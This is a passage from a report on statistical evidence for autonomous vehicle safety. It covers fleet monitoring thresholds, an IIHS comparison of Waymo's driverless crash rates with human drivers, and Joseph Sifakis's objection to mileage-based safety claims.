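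Frequent updates make it impossible to collect enough evidence on rare accidents for any one version. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* warns that every software update, perhaps every week, and every change in the surroundings can invalidate earlier experience. A fleet driving 5 million miles a week would take 55 weeks to cover the 275 million fatality-free miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated. With weekly updates, no version would cover more than 2% of that distance. An assessor who adds up the miles of all versions assumes that no update made the car less safe.

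### What monitoring adds

Monitoring after release can show that the failure rate is higher than the assessment claimed. Suppose the bound is 0.1% and the fleet reports 10,000 encounters a week. If the failure probability is at most 0.1%, there is less than a 5% chance of 16 or more failures in a week, so 16 failures are a reasonable trigger for an investigation. If the true probability is 0.2%, the fleet has an 84% chance of reaching this trigger in a given week. Because the operator repeats the check every week, a failure probability of exactly 0.1% would still cause two or three false alarms a year.

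Late detections can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt in a collision. If a car first detects a stationary obstacle at 20 metres on a clear, straight road, it must have missed the obstacle in earlier images. The operator can therefore count late detections without labelling every image. An obstacle that the car never detects and never hits leaves no such record, so the operator also needs people or a separate sensor to check a random sample of drives.

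Monitoring also shows whether the operational profile has changed. Dong and colleagues suggest continuously re-estimating the main parameters of their reliability model, so that the safety argument changes with the data. CUBICS can do this for each combination of conditions. If a fleet meets more fog than expected, its bound can then be recalculated before any failure occurs.

### Road crash records

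The largest independent test of such monitoring so far is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS study that compares Waymo's driverless taxis with human drivers, using crashes in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the human drivers' rate of 4.06.

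The main difficulty was counting the same kind of crash for automated cars and human drivers. American companies had to report even trivial contact, while people often do not report minor crashes to the police. Teoh and colleagues reduced 1,692 reports from several companies to 977 separate incidents, then removed those that were not real crashes, did not happen on public roads or did not involve the automation. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 159 of these crashes to the police. Sixty-four of the 159 involved Waymo cars without a human driver.

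The human figure covers all four cities, but Waymo drove more than half of its miles in Phoenix, where human drivers crash most often. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city gives a human rate of 3.84 crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate is still 67% lower, so the mix of cities does not explain the gap.

The result is much less certain for particular kinds of crash. A ratio below 1 in the table means that Waymo's rate was lower.

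| Kind of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate divided by human rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| With nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.32 |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |
| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |

Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in 50 million miles, but that is too few miles to show that they cause fewer deaths than human drivers. The 95% upper bound is 6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate of 2.2 in the same data. The injury figures are also skewed in Waymo's favour because about half of its crashed cars were empty.

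The comparison itself has other limits. Deciding which crashes a person would have reported is subjective, although Teoh and colleagues counted doubtful cases against Waymo. The study excluded motorways, and the human mileage covers wider areas than Waymo served. The human rate also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a lower crash rate does not show that a car meets the Chinese standard's benchmark of a competent, attentive driver. Only Waymo published its driverless mileage, so the same calculation was impossible for other companies. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) concludes that the federal reporting system needs improvement before it can monitor a large expansion.

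A crash rate for the whole vehicle gives little information about perception in a rare condition. Only two of the 64 crashes happened on wet roads, and nobody published how many miles the cars drove in rain or darkness. Suppose dense fog accounted for 0.1% of the 50 million miles, and the cars crashed 20 times as often per mile in fog. They would have averaged about 1.3 crashes in fog, with a 28% chance of none. The overall rate would have risen only from 1.28 to 1.30 crashes per million miles.

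Most of the crashes may not have involved a perception failure, since the Waymo car was not the striking vehicle in 53 of the 64. Waymo's cars also combine cameras with radar and laser sensors, so the crash rate could be low even if the camera detector often fails, as long as the other sensors work.

### The dispute over mileage

Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2007, objects to using mileage as proof of safety. In an interview published in October, *对话图灵奖得主希发基思* (肖, 2026), he said that an American company's claim of 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident made no technical sense. He said simulated miles are meaningless unless the company relates them to real driving and states the weather, roads and vehicle configuration.

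Sifakis's more basic objection is that nobody has a *coverage criterion* for autonomous vehicles, a way to show that the tests include every possible dangerous situation. Such criteria exist for conventional software. He argues that without one, there is no scientific basis for calling a robotaxi safe. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) describes research on testing as fragmented, with no sound basis for judging what each method contributes. Sifakis prefers China's approach of written rules and compliance tests to American companies' publication of their own statistics. He also advises Caocao, a Chinese ride-hailing company that plans to run 100,000 robotaxis by 2030.

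Defenders of statistical evidence had already answered parts of this objection. After the IIHS study appeared in July, Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, told Smart Cities Dive that people should judge these vehicles by consistent data from millions of miles, not by a single incident or viral video. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* makes a more limited case, agreeing with the safety engineer Phil Koopman that it is normally wrong to assume conditions stay the same. But the contributor argues that if the evidence is too weak even under that assumption, the calculation still shows that the claim is overoptimistic.

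Sifakis's objection is strongest against simulated mileage, which cannot show how often the real car fails where the simulator predicts success. Simulation is still useful in development, and Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes it as a way to discover rare events before the company's cars encounter them on the road.

A random sample of real encounters can bound the average failure probability without covering every kind of situation. Suppose there are a million kinds. A sample of 3,000 encounters can include at most 0.3% of them, yet if no encounter ends in failure, the 95% upper bound on the average failure probability is 0.1%. This is because common situations are likely to appear in the sample, and rare ones contribute little to the average. The sample does need to cover every situation if the claim is about each one separately, or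 if the car will later drive where the rare ones are common.

A coverage criterion would not remove the need for statistics either, because the tester would still have to repeat each test many times. Sifakis estimates that driving involves about 15 manoeuvres, which engineers can verify one at a time before moving on to the harder problem of verifying combinations. Fifteen manoeuvres form 105 pairs. A 1% bound for every pair would take at least 31,395 failure-free tests, and varying the weather would add more.
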